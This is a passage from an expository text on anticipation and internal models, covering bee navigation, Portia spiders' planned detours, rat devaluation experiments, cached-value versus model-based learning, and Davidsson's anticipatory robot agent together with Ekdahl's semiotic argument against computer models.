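The bees that went to the feeder first are harder for this account to explain. The bee's running vector did not include the journey in the box. If she set out for the feeder by path integration at the end of her flight west, she would fly 400 metres east and arrive back at the release point. Cruse and Wehner suggest that such a bee wants to go out and go home at the same time, and alternates between the two. In the example, alternating between east and south would take her roughly southeast, towards the feeder. They concede that they can't explain why she would be in this state. One of their reviewers suggested a simpler explanation, that she might have come across a landmark from an outward trip.

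A release site can be unfamiliar because the bee has never flown home from it or because she has never seen the area. The two accounts differ only about release sites in areas she knows.

| Situation | Prediction if the bee has a map | Prediction if she has path integration and remembered views |
|---|---|---|
| Just after release | She flies the course that leads from the feeder to the hive | The same |
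| Searching over land she knows, at a place she has never flown home from | Once she recognises the area, she can fly straight to the hive or the feeder | She searches until a remembered view gives her a direction |
| Searching over land she has never seen | She has no direct course and has to keep searching | The same |
| Searching over land she knows, with her internal clock running late | She flies home correctly, using the ground | She goes wrong if she stored the direction relative to the sun, but not if she steers by the view itself |

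James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tested the effect of a late clock in experiments published in 2014. A bee needs to know the time to use the sun as a compass, because the sun's direction shifts by about 15 degrees an hour on average. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slows or even stops the internal clock and could put the compass out by about 90 degrees. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) reports that the bees first flew off course, to the east, but once they began to search, they got home as well as untreated bees did. This result counts against the simulated bee, whose landmarks are paired with compass directions. If it used the sun to find those directions, a late clock should have led it astray again during the search.

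In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014), Allen Cheung and colleagues objected that the argument for a map required the curious assumption that the landscape gave a bee enough visual information to tell where she was, but not enough to guide her home without a map. A bee might need neither the sun nor a map if she remembers how the land looks on the way home and flies so that her view keeps matching that memory.

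The map's defenders point out that the skyline at the test site varied by no more than two degrees and that nothing tall stood on the ground, so the bees had few distant features to match. But they also believe the bees used structures on the ground to find their way home, so the bees had something to see. The experiment is good evidence against stored compass directions as the bee's only guide, but weaker evidence against remembered views in general.

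More recent work may offer a middle position. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory at once and recall them at a familiar place to get home. A bee with enough of these could have a *vector map*, in which vectors link known places without a single coordinate system for the whole area. Patel and colleagues call their result a plausible foundation for such flexible navigation. Researchers would still need to show that the bee combines two stored vectors, which the simulated insect cannot do.

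An experimenter could test this by carrying a bee in the dark from the hive to food site A, which she knows, and letting her set out for B. Her running vector would be zero. If she used only her stored vector for B, she would fly 400 metres north from A and miss B by 300 metres. If she recognised A and could combine the two memories, she would fly northwest. The experimenter would have to choose ground where no view alone could lead her to B.

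### The spider on the tower

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders from Africa, Asia and Australia that prefers to eat other spiders. Since the prey may bite back, *Portia* often approaches by a roundabout route that ends in a good position for an attack. It sees unusually well for such a small animal, so researchers can test how it uses what it sees in a single look.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) put spiders on top of a tower from which they could see two boxes, one with prey in it. The boxes were too far away to reach by jumping, and the tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. A separate walkway led from the platform to each box. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down, cross the platform and find the start of the correct walkway, sometimes after passing the start of the wrong one. All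 15 species tested chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in total, 251 of 266 spiders chose correctly, a success rate of 94 per cent where guessing would give 50. The prey were lures made from dead spiders, and the experimenters removed the lures as soon as the test spider left the tower, so it couldn't look up halfway to check. Each spider had one trial and no training, so it couldn't have learned from earlier mistakes.

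*Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) describes experiments in which the spiders sometimes had a direct causeway as well as the roundabout path. After seeing prey, they took the causeway more often when there was one and the detour more often when there wasn't. After seeing only pieces of leaf, they never took the detour, so taking it wasn't a fixed response to standing on a tower.

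*Portia* may not need to remember its whole route. It might look from the prey back along the walkway, find where the walkway starts, and remember only that spot. It could then go there and follow the walkway. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (2023) gives some support to this idea, since the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they came down the tower. On this reading, *Portia* remembers a useful intermediate goal, which is less than the office robot's floor plan. The spider still chooses a sensible route before taking a step, and to do so it has to look at how the walkways are connected.

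*Portia* also remembers what was at the end of the detour. In one experiment, a spider saw a lure and got ready to attack, then a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked when the shutter rose on a different kind of prey than when it rose on the same lure. Turning the lure to face another way made no difference. In a similar experiment, the number of lures changed while the spider was climbing a second tower and couldn't see them. Spiders became less willing to finish the detour if the number had changed between one and two or between two and three, in either direction. They didn't respond to a change from three to four or even to six. Cross and colleagues think the spider holds the original scene in memory for up to 21 minutes and compares it with what it finds.

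The experimenters changed what the spiders found, and the spiders held back even when there was more prey than before, so they seem to have responded to the mismatch and not to the value of a meal. To test revaluation, the experimenters would have had to make the prey less attractive while the spider was on its way, and check whether it turned back before seeing the lure again.

Of the three animals, *Portia* meets Pezzulo and Castelfranchi's criterion most clearly, because its memory of prey it can no longer see guides its later approach. A displaced bee also acts on what it can't see, but so does Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant, whose continually updated vector points to a nest that is out of view. If the criterion requires only acting on something absent, path integration is enough. A stricter reading requires the animal to generate the representation itself, rather than have a passing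 landmark trigger it, and the two sides disagree about whether the bee does this.

Perry and Chittka think that foresight may require less of a small brain than a separate routine for each difficulty, including some that exist only in laboratories. They cite an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to the centre of a platform for a reward of sugar water. The demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had glued the other two down. When the observers, who had never rolled a ball, had their turn with all three balls loose, they took the nearest one, even if it was black instead of the yellow they had seen. A bee copying the demonstrator would have gone to the farthest ball, so the observers seem to have learned what the result should be and found an easier way to get there. However, a preference for nearby objects, combined with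 the knowledge that balls belong in the middle, might produce the same choice.

### From a model to a feeling

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein drew a much bolder conclusion from the insect brain in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), arguing that insects have subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be one. They start from a theory about vertebrates, in which structures in the midbrain combine information about the animal's body and surroundings into a single simulation of the animal moving through space. On this theory, the simulation is enough for a basic form of experience, even without the cortex.

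Barron and Klein then argued that insects have a simulation equivalent to the one in vertebrates. As Perry and Chittka summarise the proposal, the *central complex*, an ancient part of the arthropod brain, is crucial for selecting actions and integrates what the animal sees, how it is moving, what it remembers and what it currently wants. If such a simulation produces experience in vertebrates, it should do so in insects.

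Critics can attack the premise about vertebrates. An animal that has lost its cortex can still orient itself and move towards things, but the question is whether it feels anything as it does so. Brian Key and colleagues, whom *Insect Consciousness* (2021) places at the opposite extreme from Barron and Klein, deny that anyone knows anything about whether insects have experiences.

Others doubt that having a simulation implies having feelings. *Insect Consciousness* separates knowledge from experience. Knowledge enables particular kinds of behaviour, and in that sense a robot arguably knows where the objects around it are, but experience has no such functional definition. A robot vacuum cleaner may combine a map of the flat, its own position and its battery level to decide where to go next. This is a modest version of the integration that Barron and Klein describe, yet few people would conclude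 that the machine feels anything. Someone who accepts their argument has to either say what the insect's simulation has that the vacuum cleaner's lacks or accept that the vacuum cleaner may have experiences too.

Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, the builder of the simulated insect, suggested in another response that it would be better to avoid the *hard problem*, the question of why any brain process should come with a feeling. They thought using mental simulation to look ahead was already a crucial step, which researchers could study without solving the hard problem.

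Barron and Klein titled their reply to critics *Crawling around the hard problem of consciousness*, which describes their method well. They argue from a similarity between brains and don't explain why a simulation should feel like anything. This is a legitimate way to argue, and people use it whenever they infer that a dog is in pain. But it makes the case for insects depend on the theory about vertebrates. Anyone who thinks that experience requires a cortex, or something that works like one, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

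The evidence about maps and plans doesn't settle whether these animals have experiences. *Portia* could hold a scene in memory for 21 minutes without feeling anything, and an insect with no map might still feel pain. On the semantic reading, an insect that has experiences would be more likely to have a model that means something to it, but one would still have to show that the particular memory in question does.

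Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, look for several kinds of evidence at once, including emotion, attention, sleep, prediction and the distinction between self and other. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) cites their example of male fruit flies that seek out alcohol when they get no chance to mate, although drinking it shortens their lives. Chittka and colleagues accept that formal certainty about consciousness in insects is impossible, and note that researchers don't agree on what produces it in humans either.

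The recent New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness weighs evidence in a similar way and concludes that there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) questions how much a list of behavioural signs can show without a theory. Insects have hard bodies, short lives and tiny brains, so a sign that seems convincing in a mammal may be difficult to interpret in a fly. Even if the signs were clear evidence of experience, they would not explain how an insect came to have it or what use it was.

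## Rats and people: habits and plans

Since about 1980, psychologists have run experiments that change how much a rat wants the result of its action. The experiments with *Portia* did not change how much the spider wanted its prey. Rats often pass this revaluation test, but rats with more practice at the same task can fail it. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on which result the animal expects and how much the animal wants that result now. A *habit* is an action that the situation triggers regardless of how much the animal now wants the result.

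### Ten days without food

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that habits could explain everything an animal learns. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing lines. Butz and Hoffmann (2002), in *Anticipations Control Behavior*, trace the idea to Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which says that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done there. The animal keeps no record of the reward itself. On this theory, when a rat wanders through a maze and finds no food, nothing strengthens the correct turns.

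Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with hungry rats, which ran once a day through a maze of T-shaped junctions. One group found food in the goal box every day and made fewer and fewer errors. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found the goal box empty for ten days and found food there on the eleventh. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure, shows this group doing as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. *Tell me why* adds that the third group became faster than those rats. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

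The result is less decisive than its fame suggests. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to their common claim that the experiment proves animals can learn without reward. He also denied that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. Tolman and Honzik took two of their three groups from one study and the third from another. The rats that found no food may still have had a small reward, since reaching the goal box got them out of the maze. That alone might have slowly led them to prefer the correct turns, and food would then have given them a stronger motive to follow those preferences.

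### A score or a prediction

Two simple algorithms make this disagreement precise. Programmers also use both of them in artificial agents trained by reward.

The first algorithm stores a *cached value*, which is a score for each action with no record of what the action leads to. After each attempt the score moves part of the way towards the reward that the animal has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

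where Q is the score, r is the reward and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the score moves. The other algorithm stores a *transition model*, a record of which state follows which action. It keeps the worth of each result separately, and works out what an action is worth by looking up where the action leads.

Suppose a rat at a junction has learned that the food on the left is worth 10 and the food on the right 6. Then the food on the left goes bad and is worth 0. With α = 0.2, the cached value of turning left falls to 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8 after one bad meal, 6.4 after the second and 5.12 after the third. If the planner learns about the spoiling before it sets out, it only has to change the value of the food on the left from 10 to 0.

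| | Cached value of left | Cached-value rat turns | Planner's value of left | Planner turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial after the spoiling | 10 | Left | 0 | Right |
| Second trial | 8 | Left | 0 | Right |
| Third trial | 6.4 | Left | 0 | Right |
| Fourth trial | 5.12 | Right | 0 | Right |

A higher α would make the first rat switch sooner. With α = 0.5, the score would drop to 5 after a single bad meal. But no value of α lets the rat switch before that meal, because the rule changes an action's score only after the rat has taken that action.

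When food lies several turns ahead in a maze, the cached-value rule moves the score of each turn towards the best score available at the next junction. In the simplest version, the first meal raises only the score of the last turn, the next trial raises the score of the turn before it, and so on back to the start. In a maze with fourteen junctions, the food would take about fourteen trials to affect the choice at the first junction, but Tolman and Honzik's rats needed only one. The rule has trouble explaining this if the rats had learned nothing before the food came, but not if they already slightly preferred every correct turn.

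Cached values have the advantage of requiring little computation. At the entrance to a maze with fourteen junctions, a rat that plans has 2^14 = 16,384 sequences of turns to choose from, while a rat that uses cached values compares only two scores at each junction.

### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a much cleaner test in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats had eaten pellets. A comparison group also received pellets and injections, but not together. The first group developed an aversion to the pellets. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing.

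The test depends on withholding the pellets. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned from experience that pressing now led to something nasty, and a cached value would have fallen in the ordinary way. With no pellets, a rat with only a cached value would have started the test with that value unchanged from before it fell ill. The rats whose pellets had made them ill pressed less than the others.

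Butz and Hoffmann describe a 1985 experiment in which Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested whether illness simply puts rats off working. They taught each rat two actions. For example, pressing a lever brought food pellets and pulling a chain brought sugar solution. They then made one of these foods unappealing while the lever and chain were out of reach. When the rats could choose again, they preferred the action that had led to the other food. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions. The result was much the same when the experimenters instead let the rats eat one food until they had had enough of it.

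In 1990 Colwill and Rescorla made the task harder. During a noise, the lever brought pellets and the chain brought sugar solution. When a light was on, the foods were swapped. After the sugar solution had made the rats ill, they preferred the lever during the noise and the chain when the light was on. A general dislike of the lever or the chain can't explain this switch, so the rats must have stored which action led to which food in which situation.

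The rat learned in one place that pulling the chain brings sugar solution, and at another time that sugar solution makes it ill. It put the two together without ever having become ill after pulling the chain. The experiments on wasps and bees did not show this ability to combine separate memories, which Cruse and Wehner used to distinguish cognitive systems from reactive ones.

Rats can also fail the test because they lack information. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes hungry rats that learned to press for pellets and were then tested when less hungry. They pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. Apparently a rat has to eat the pellets in that state to learn that they are less attractive. A planner with a perfect transition model but an out-of-date value for pellets would also keep pressing.

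### When more practice makes a habit

With enough practice, some rats stop adjusting when the food they work for loses its value. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after the food had made them ill, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Dickinson and others later found similar effects. Each repetition may strengthen the connection between the lever and the press until the rat no longer consults its expectations, but these results don't establish that.

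Repetition can't fully explain habits. Colwill and Rescorla found that their rats still responded to devaluation after extensive training. In another experiment, rats trained extensively on a lever and a chain in separate daily sessions. After eating their fill of one food, they kept pressing the lever for it but pulled the chain less. The same rats therefore used the lever out of habit and the chain according to a plan.

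Dickinson's explanation is that habits form when the rat experiences little connection between effort and reward during training. On an *interval schedule*, the next pellet becomes available after a certain time, so pressing faster gains the rat very little. On a *ratio schedule*, the pellet comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings it sooner. If he is right, ratio schedules should protect against habits. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats stayed goal-directed after long training on such schedules, and that their goal-directed control seemed to grow.

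### The successor representation

An animal could pass all of these devaluation tests without a transition model. The *successor representation* stores, for each action, how often the animal can expect to be in each place afterwards. In the equation that Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, use, the value of an action is

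Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′),

where s is the present place, a is the action, M(s, s′, a) is the expected number of later visits to the place s′ (with visits in the distant future counting for less), and R(s′) is the reward there. The sum runs over all places.

This version of the earlier example adds a small lobby between the junction and the food on each side, and ignores the discount for delay. A rat that turns left always reaches the food worth 10, so M is 1 for that food and turning left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. If the rat learns elsewhere that this food makes it ill, R falls to 0, and so does the value of turning left. The rat then turns right on the next trial, as the planner would.

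This time the food stays as it was, but the experimenter closes the door between it and the left-hand lobby, then puts the rat in that lobby, where it finds the door closed. The rat can correct its expectations about what follows from the lobby. But the figure for turning left at the junction is stored separately and is still 1, so when the rat is back at the junction, it turns left. A planner would have deleted the step from the lobby to the food, found that left no longer led anywhere useful, and turned right. The rat with the successor representation fails because it has stored totals and not the individual steps. To correct the totals, it has to walk the route again or replay the experience from memory, as some programs do.

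It also chooses wrongly after some changes of reward, because M reflects how the animal used to behave. Suppose the left-hand lobby also leads to a second cup, with food worth 2, which the rat has always passed by on its way to the food worth 10. The experimenter spoils the better food and raises the value of the second cup to 9. This rat values left at 1 × 0 + 0 × 9 = 0, so it goes right for 6. The planner goes left and collects 9.

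Real rats show this kind of dependence on past behaviour. Menezes and colleagues discuss an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze for five days, with each visit ending when they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. Others explored for just as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the way to the food faster than rats that had not explored, and the rats whose visits had ended at the right spot did best. In a similar experiment with rats swimming to a hidden platform, practice with the platform in the wrong place slowed them at first, but they overtook the beginners once they had found the right place.

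Menezes and colleagues gave a simulated rat 50 trials without reward and then 50 with reward. Its successor representation learned best when the unrewarded exploration had ended at the future goal, and real rats had shown the same pattern. But the researchers had programmed the simulated rat to replay staying at the goal after visits that ended there, to imitate the time real rats spend shut in the goal box, and this extra step may explain part of the advantage. Better exploration would also help a planner, so the match with real rats is suggestive but doesn't rule out planning.

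A detour would separate the two better, but the evidence from rats is weaker for detours. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked a path that rats had learned, opened several new ones, and reported that the rats could take a short cut to the goal. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate this, which few psychologists seem to know. People have done somewhat better. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adapted both when rewards changed and when the connections between places changed, but more easily when rewards changed. This suggests that people combine stored totals with some planning or replay.

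### A program that had a model and didn't use it

Butz and Hoffmann tried to reproduce the rats' behaviour with a learning program called ACS2. It learns a set of rules, each containing a situation, an action and the expected effect, so the rules together form a transition model. Each rule also includes a predicted reward, which the program updates in the same way as the cached value Q.

In the simulation of Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 experiment, the program had 204 training trials, 100 trials with one food spoiled and 50 test trials, roughly as many as the rats had. The results were averaged over 1,000 runs. The basic program failed. It could have used its rules to work out that, say, the lever led to the spoiled food, but it chose between actions by their predicted rewards. Because the lever and the chain had been absent during the trials with the spoiled food, those predictions had not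 changed.

Either of two additions solved the problem. With *lookahead*, the program predicts the result of each available action before choosing one, and takes into account the highest reward it predicts from there. With *mental acting*, it goes through its rules between real actions and corrects its reward predictions based on what should follow. Butz and Hoffmann compare this to imagining or dreaming. A program that does this can pass the revaluation test with cached values, because it has updated them before the test. Butz and Hoffmann accept that their results can't show which of these mechanisms, if either, rats use.

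So a system can have a model and still fail the test, because it doesn't use the model when it acts. This is one way to think about the overtrained rat, which may still have stored what the lever leads to.

Another of their simulations passed for a less convincing reason. It copied a 1990 experiment by Rescorla in which, when a light was on, the lever and the chain each led to a different food. One of these pairings also held during a noise, and the other during a tone. Rescorla then stopped rewarding both actions under the light. In later tests with the noise and the tone, the rats avoided the action whose pairing with its food had no longer been rewarded under the light.

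The basic program, without lookahead or mental acting, did the same, but only because the programmers had left out part of the rats' experience. It had formed a general rule, roughly "if there is no tone, the lever leads to this food", which covered both the light and the noise. When the lever stopped producing food under the light, the rule's reward prediction fell, and the lever became less attractive during the noise too. But Rescorla's rats had also experienced pauses with no signal, when neither action worked. Once the simulation included these pauses, "no tone" no longer predicted food reliably, and the preference disappeared.

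### Water jars

People also seem to anticipate the result of an action before they perform it. In an experiment by Wilfried Kunde (2001), reported by Butz and Hoffmann, people pressed a key hard or softly depending on the colour of a signal. They responded about 50 milliseconds faster when a hard press produced a loud tone and a soft press a soft one than when the tones were reversed. The tone came after the press, so it could affect how quickly they responded only if they already expected it.

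But people can be as set in their ways as an overtrained rat. The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known demonstration in 1942. He asked people to measure out a given amount of water with three jars of known size. With jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling B, pouring off enough to fill A once, and then filling C twice:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100.

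Luchins first gave people several problems that the same long method solved. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The long method works here too (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. The share who kept to the long method varied by group, but it was usually well over half and often about three-quarters. People who had not practised the method hardly ever used it on such problems.

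Riegler takes this as a sign that people do not use an inner model to anticipate, since they could consult such a model for a better solution. That conclusion is too strong, because the long method still gives the right amount, so people don't need to look for another, and looking takes effort. Keeping to the long method is also not a failure of the revaluation test, because 20 units of water are worth as much as before.

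In a harder case, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The long method gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, while the short method, 28 − 3, gives the right answer. Many people who had practised the long method failed to find the short one, although people without the practice found the problem easy. The practised people could hardly have lacked a model of three jars, so the practice must have affected how they searched. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, more of them found the short method. An experimenter can't remind overtrained rats in this way, so it is harder to tell whether they have lost their knowledge of the result or merely stopped using it.

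Riegler also cites Karl Duncker's candle problem, which has a similar lesson about new uses. Duncker asked people to fix a candle to a door and gave them matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the door as a shelf. People who saw the box only as a container missed this solution.

### The two-step task

Since 2011, many researchers have tried to measure planning and habit in the same person with a computer game called the *two-step task*, devised by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. The player first chooses between two symbols, for example a red one and a blue one. Red leads to room A 70 per cent of the time and to room B otherwise. Blue has the opposite odds. In the room, the player chooses again and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

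Trials with an unlikely transition are the informative ones. Suppose the player chooses red, happens to land in room B and wins. A player who relies on cached values will tend to choose red again, because red came before a win, whereas a planner will tend to choose blue, because the win makes room B look better and blue usually leads there.

Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Let both symbols and both rooms start with a value of 0.5, let a win count as 1, and take α = 0.2 again. For the cached-value player, red rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and blue stays at 0.5. For the planner, room B rises to 0.6, so that

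- red is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- blue is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

After a win by the usual route, both players would repeat their choice, so those trials say nothing about which method a person uses.

Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine cached values with planning. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected if they relied on cached values, but this effect was weaker after an unlikely transition, as expected if they planned. Later researchers used the task to compare people by how much they plan.

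Critics have questioned both parts of this measure. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a program can produce the planner's pattern without planning. The program treats the outcome of the last round as part of the present situation, and learns by reward to choose blue after winning in room B. This works like the long list in the detour test. The game has so few situations that a player with enough practice could learn a habit for each, which is a particular concern with animals that play thousands of rounds.

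In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised the opposite problem by showing that players who plan, but misunderstand how the game works, can look as if they are partly following habits. When they explained the game more carefully, with a story that gave a reason for the unlikely transitions, people's choices looked almost entirely planned. At least some of the apparent habits in earlier studies may therefore have been good planning with a wrong model. Together, the two criticisms mean that an experimenter can't tell from a score on this task which method a player used without also knowing what the player believes about the game and how much they have practiced.

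### Trying to give people habits

Overtraining should provide a more direct test, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to reproduce Adams's rat result in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done so in 2009. They trained people to press buttons for two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value.

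Researchers also mean different things by a habit. Some ask people how automatic an action feels, and others measure how fast it has become. In *Learning habits*, people responded to the colours of words, most of which usually appeared in one particular colour. They were faster overall with words they had practised over two days, and the usual colour helped them more with those words than with words introduced on the second day. This shows stronger learning, but it doesn't show whether they would have continued if the response had become pointless, as a devaluation test would.

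In people, as in rats, the kind of training seems to matter as well as the amount. Ulrike Klossek and colleagues (2011) taught young children two actions, each of which started a different video clip. Some children could choose between the actions during training, while others had only one available at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed one of the clips until the children were bored with it. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the action for the other clip, but the rest used both actions equally.

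Adults may also have habits that don't show. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people spend days practising which key to press for each of several symbols, and then changed some of the keys. People who had enough time pressed the new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old one. The habit had formed, but a slower process corrected it when there was time, so a devaluation test that lets people respond at their own pace could easily miss it.

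## The computer agent and the argument that it cannot have a model

In 1994, Ekdahl, Astor and Paul Davidsson proposed a design for a computer agent that was meant to have a model of its surroundings. An *agent* is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. They started from Rosen's idea of an anticipatory system and asked how far computable functions could produce one. They thought this was really a question about language. Seven years later, Ekdahl concluded that no computer can have a model of its surroundings, and he based his argument on the same idea about language. Davidsson built a simplified version of the agent.

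### How the agent works

A reactive agent responds to each situation with a ready-made rule, which is fast but doesn't take later consequences into account. A deliberative agent works out a plan before acting, which takes time. Davidsson (1996), in *Autonomous Agents and the Concept of Concepts*, argued against relying on either method alone. His agent acts by rules, while another component looks ahead to check where they lead.

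Bouraqadi and Stinckwich (2007), in *Towards a Generic Anticipatory Agent Architecture for Mobile Robots*, list the agent's five parts:

- sensors
- effectors, such as motors
- the *Reactor*, which chooses an action from the latest sensor data
- a world model, which is a simplified picture of the surroundings built from sensor data
- the *Anticipator*, which changes the Reactor when it predicts trouble.

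The designer decides in advance which states count as trouble. The Anticipator runs the world model faster than real time, using a copy of the Reactor to make the simulated agent's decisions. If the simulated agent reaches one of those states, the Anticipator changes the real Reactor before the real agent gets there.

Bouraqadi and Stinckwich rebuilt one of Davidsson's examples, a robot in a maze. The following maze is invented. The target is four squares east and three squares south of the start. One passage runs east for three squares and stops at a wall. Another runs south for three squares, turns east and reaches the target after four more. The Reactor's only rule is to step to the free neighbouring square with the shortest straight-line distance to the target.

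With only this rule, the robot goes east, because the first square to the east is about 4.2 squares from the target and the first to the south is about 4.5. At the end of the passage it has to step back. The rule then sends it forward again, so it never gets out.

Now add the Anticipator, and let trouble mean returning to a square that the simulated robot has already visited. The Reactor considers only the robot's position, so a robot that comes back to a square will make the same choice there again. While the real robot is still at the start, the Anticipator makes these predictions:

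| Run | Predicted path | Change to the Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, east 1, east 2, east 3, east 2 | Treat east 3 as a wall |
| 2 | Start, east 1, east 2, east 1 | Treat east 2 as a wall |
| 3 | Start, east 1, start | Treat east 1 as a wall |
| 4 | Start, three squares south, four squares east to the target | None |

The real robot then sets off south, on a route it has never taken. The Anticipator had to predict sixteen steps before the robot took its first, so the world model has to run much faster than the robot. Bouraqadi and Stinckwich gave their version separate clocks for reacting and predicting, so that a robot with a low battery could predict less often.

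In *A Framework for Preventive State Anticipation*, Davidsson (2003) calls this kind of foresight preventive. The robot acts on the prediction that it will get stuck, so the prediction doesn't come true. Counting how often an agent's warnings come true would therefore be a poor way to judge them.

The Anticipator follows only what the Reactor would do, so it doesn't have to search the huge number of possible plans that Riegler pointed to. Davidsson (1997), in *Learning by linear anticipation in multi-agent systems*, calls this *linear* anticipation. The disadvantage is that the Anticipator can only reject what the Reactor was going to do. If the eastern passage had led to the target by a route twice as long, the Anticipator would not have rejected it.

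The agent uses its model to form habits by making changes to the Reactor, much as Butz and Hoffmann's program did with mental acting. These changes can also become outdated. If someone opened the wall at the end of the eastern passage, the robot would keep avoiding the passage unless the designer had included a way to cancel the change.

### Did looking ahead help?

In *An Experimental Study of Anticipation in Simple Robot Navigation*, Johansson and Balkenius describe two of Davidsson's simulations, in which agents had to pick up targets on a grid in a particular order. In the first, an anticipating agent competed with a reactive one. If the anticipating agent predicted that its rival would reach the next target first, it went to the following one instead. In the second, the agents cooperated, and anticipation reduced the total time they needed to collect all the targets. Davidsson reported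 that his anticipating agents did better than the corresponding reactive ones.

The competition favoured prediction because the Anticipator represents every other agent as purely reactive, and its rival was one. Johansson and Balkenius object more generally that a simulation necessarily contains a perfect model of its own environment, so a designer who wants perfect predictions can always have them.

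Johansson and Balkenius therefore tested two small robots in a real arena two metres square, where the robots had to swap places. A computer tracked them with an overhead camera and steered them. Some robots drove towards the goal and dodged whatever was in the way. Others planned a route around the fixed obstacles. The anticipating robots also predicted the other robot's path by working out which route they would take from its position. They tried three versions of anticipation, with different rules for which robot should give way.

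In the empty arena, the reactive robots were faster than those that only planned, and faster than one of the anticipating versions. When there were walls, the reactive robots were slower than all the others, but the anticipating robots were not significantly faster than those that only planned. With obstacles scattered at random, one of the anticipating versions had the best average time. Having a map clearly helped when there were walls, but it is less clear how much the robots gained from predicting each other.

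### Ekdahl's argument

Davidsson's agent fits the functional reading well, because the Anticipator can query the world model, the sensors can revise it, and the agent can use it to find a route it has never practised. But Ekdahl came to deny that such an agent has a model at all. In his thesis, he argued that nobody can describe notions such as belief and intention to a computer, so computer agents can never be more than instrumental. In *A general architecture for autonomous agents*, Ekdahl, Jensen and colleagues (2003) divided anticipatory systems into "true" ones, which have a model in the semantic sense, and "semi-anticipatory" ones, which have only a description, and put software agents in the second class.

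In 2008 Ekdahl, in *Semiotics, Models and Computing*, explained why he thought a computer can't interpret signs for itself. Together with his earlier work on anticipation, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer is equivalent to a *formal system*, a set of rules for deriving strings of symbols from other strings.
2. A formal system does not contain the interpretation of its symbols.
3. No language can completely describe its own interpretation process.
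4. So a programmer can't supply the missing interpretation by writing more program.
5. Having a model requires having an interpretation, so a computer has a description of its surroundings but no model of them.

Mathematicians developed formal systems so that they could check proofs without relying on what the symbols mean. To set one up, they list the symbols, the rules for forming sentences, the axioms, and the rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Deriving sentences then only requires following the rules, as in a board game. The logician Kurt Gödel said that a formal system can be defined as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. Because formulas can be coded as numbers, a computer that calculates with numbers can carry out such a procedure.

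### What logicians mean by a model

In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a structure in which those sentences are true. The structure consists of a set, called the *domain*, together with functions, relations and constants on that set. A model in this sense is what the sentences describe, whereas in everyday language a model is a copy or picture of something.

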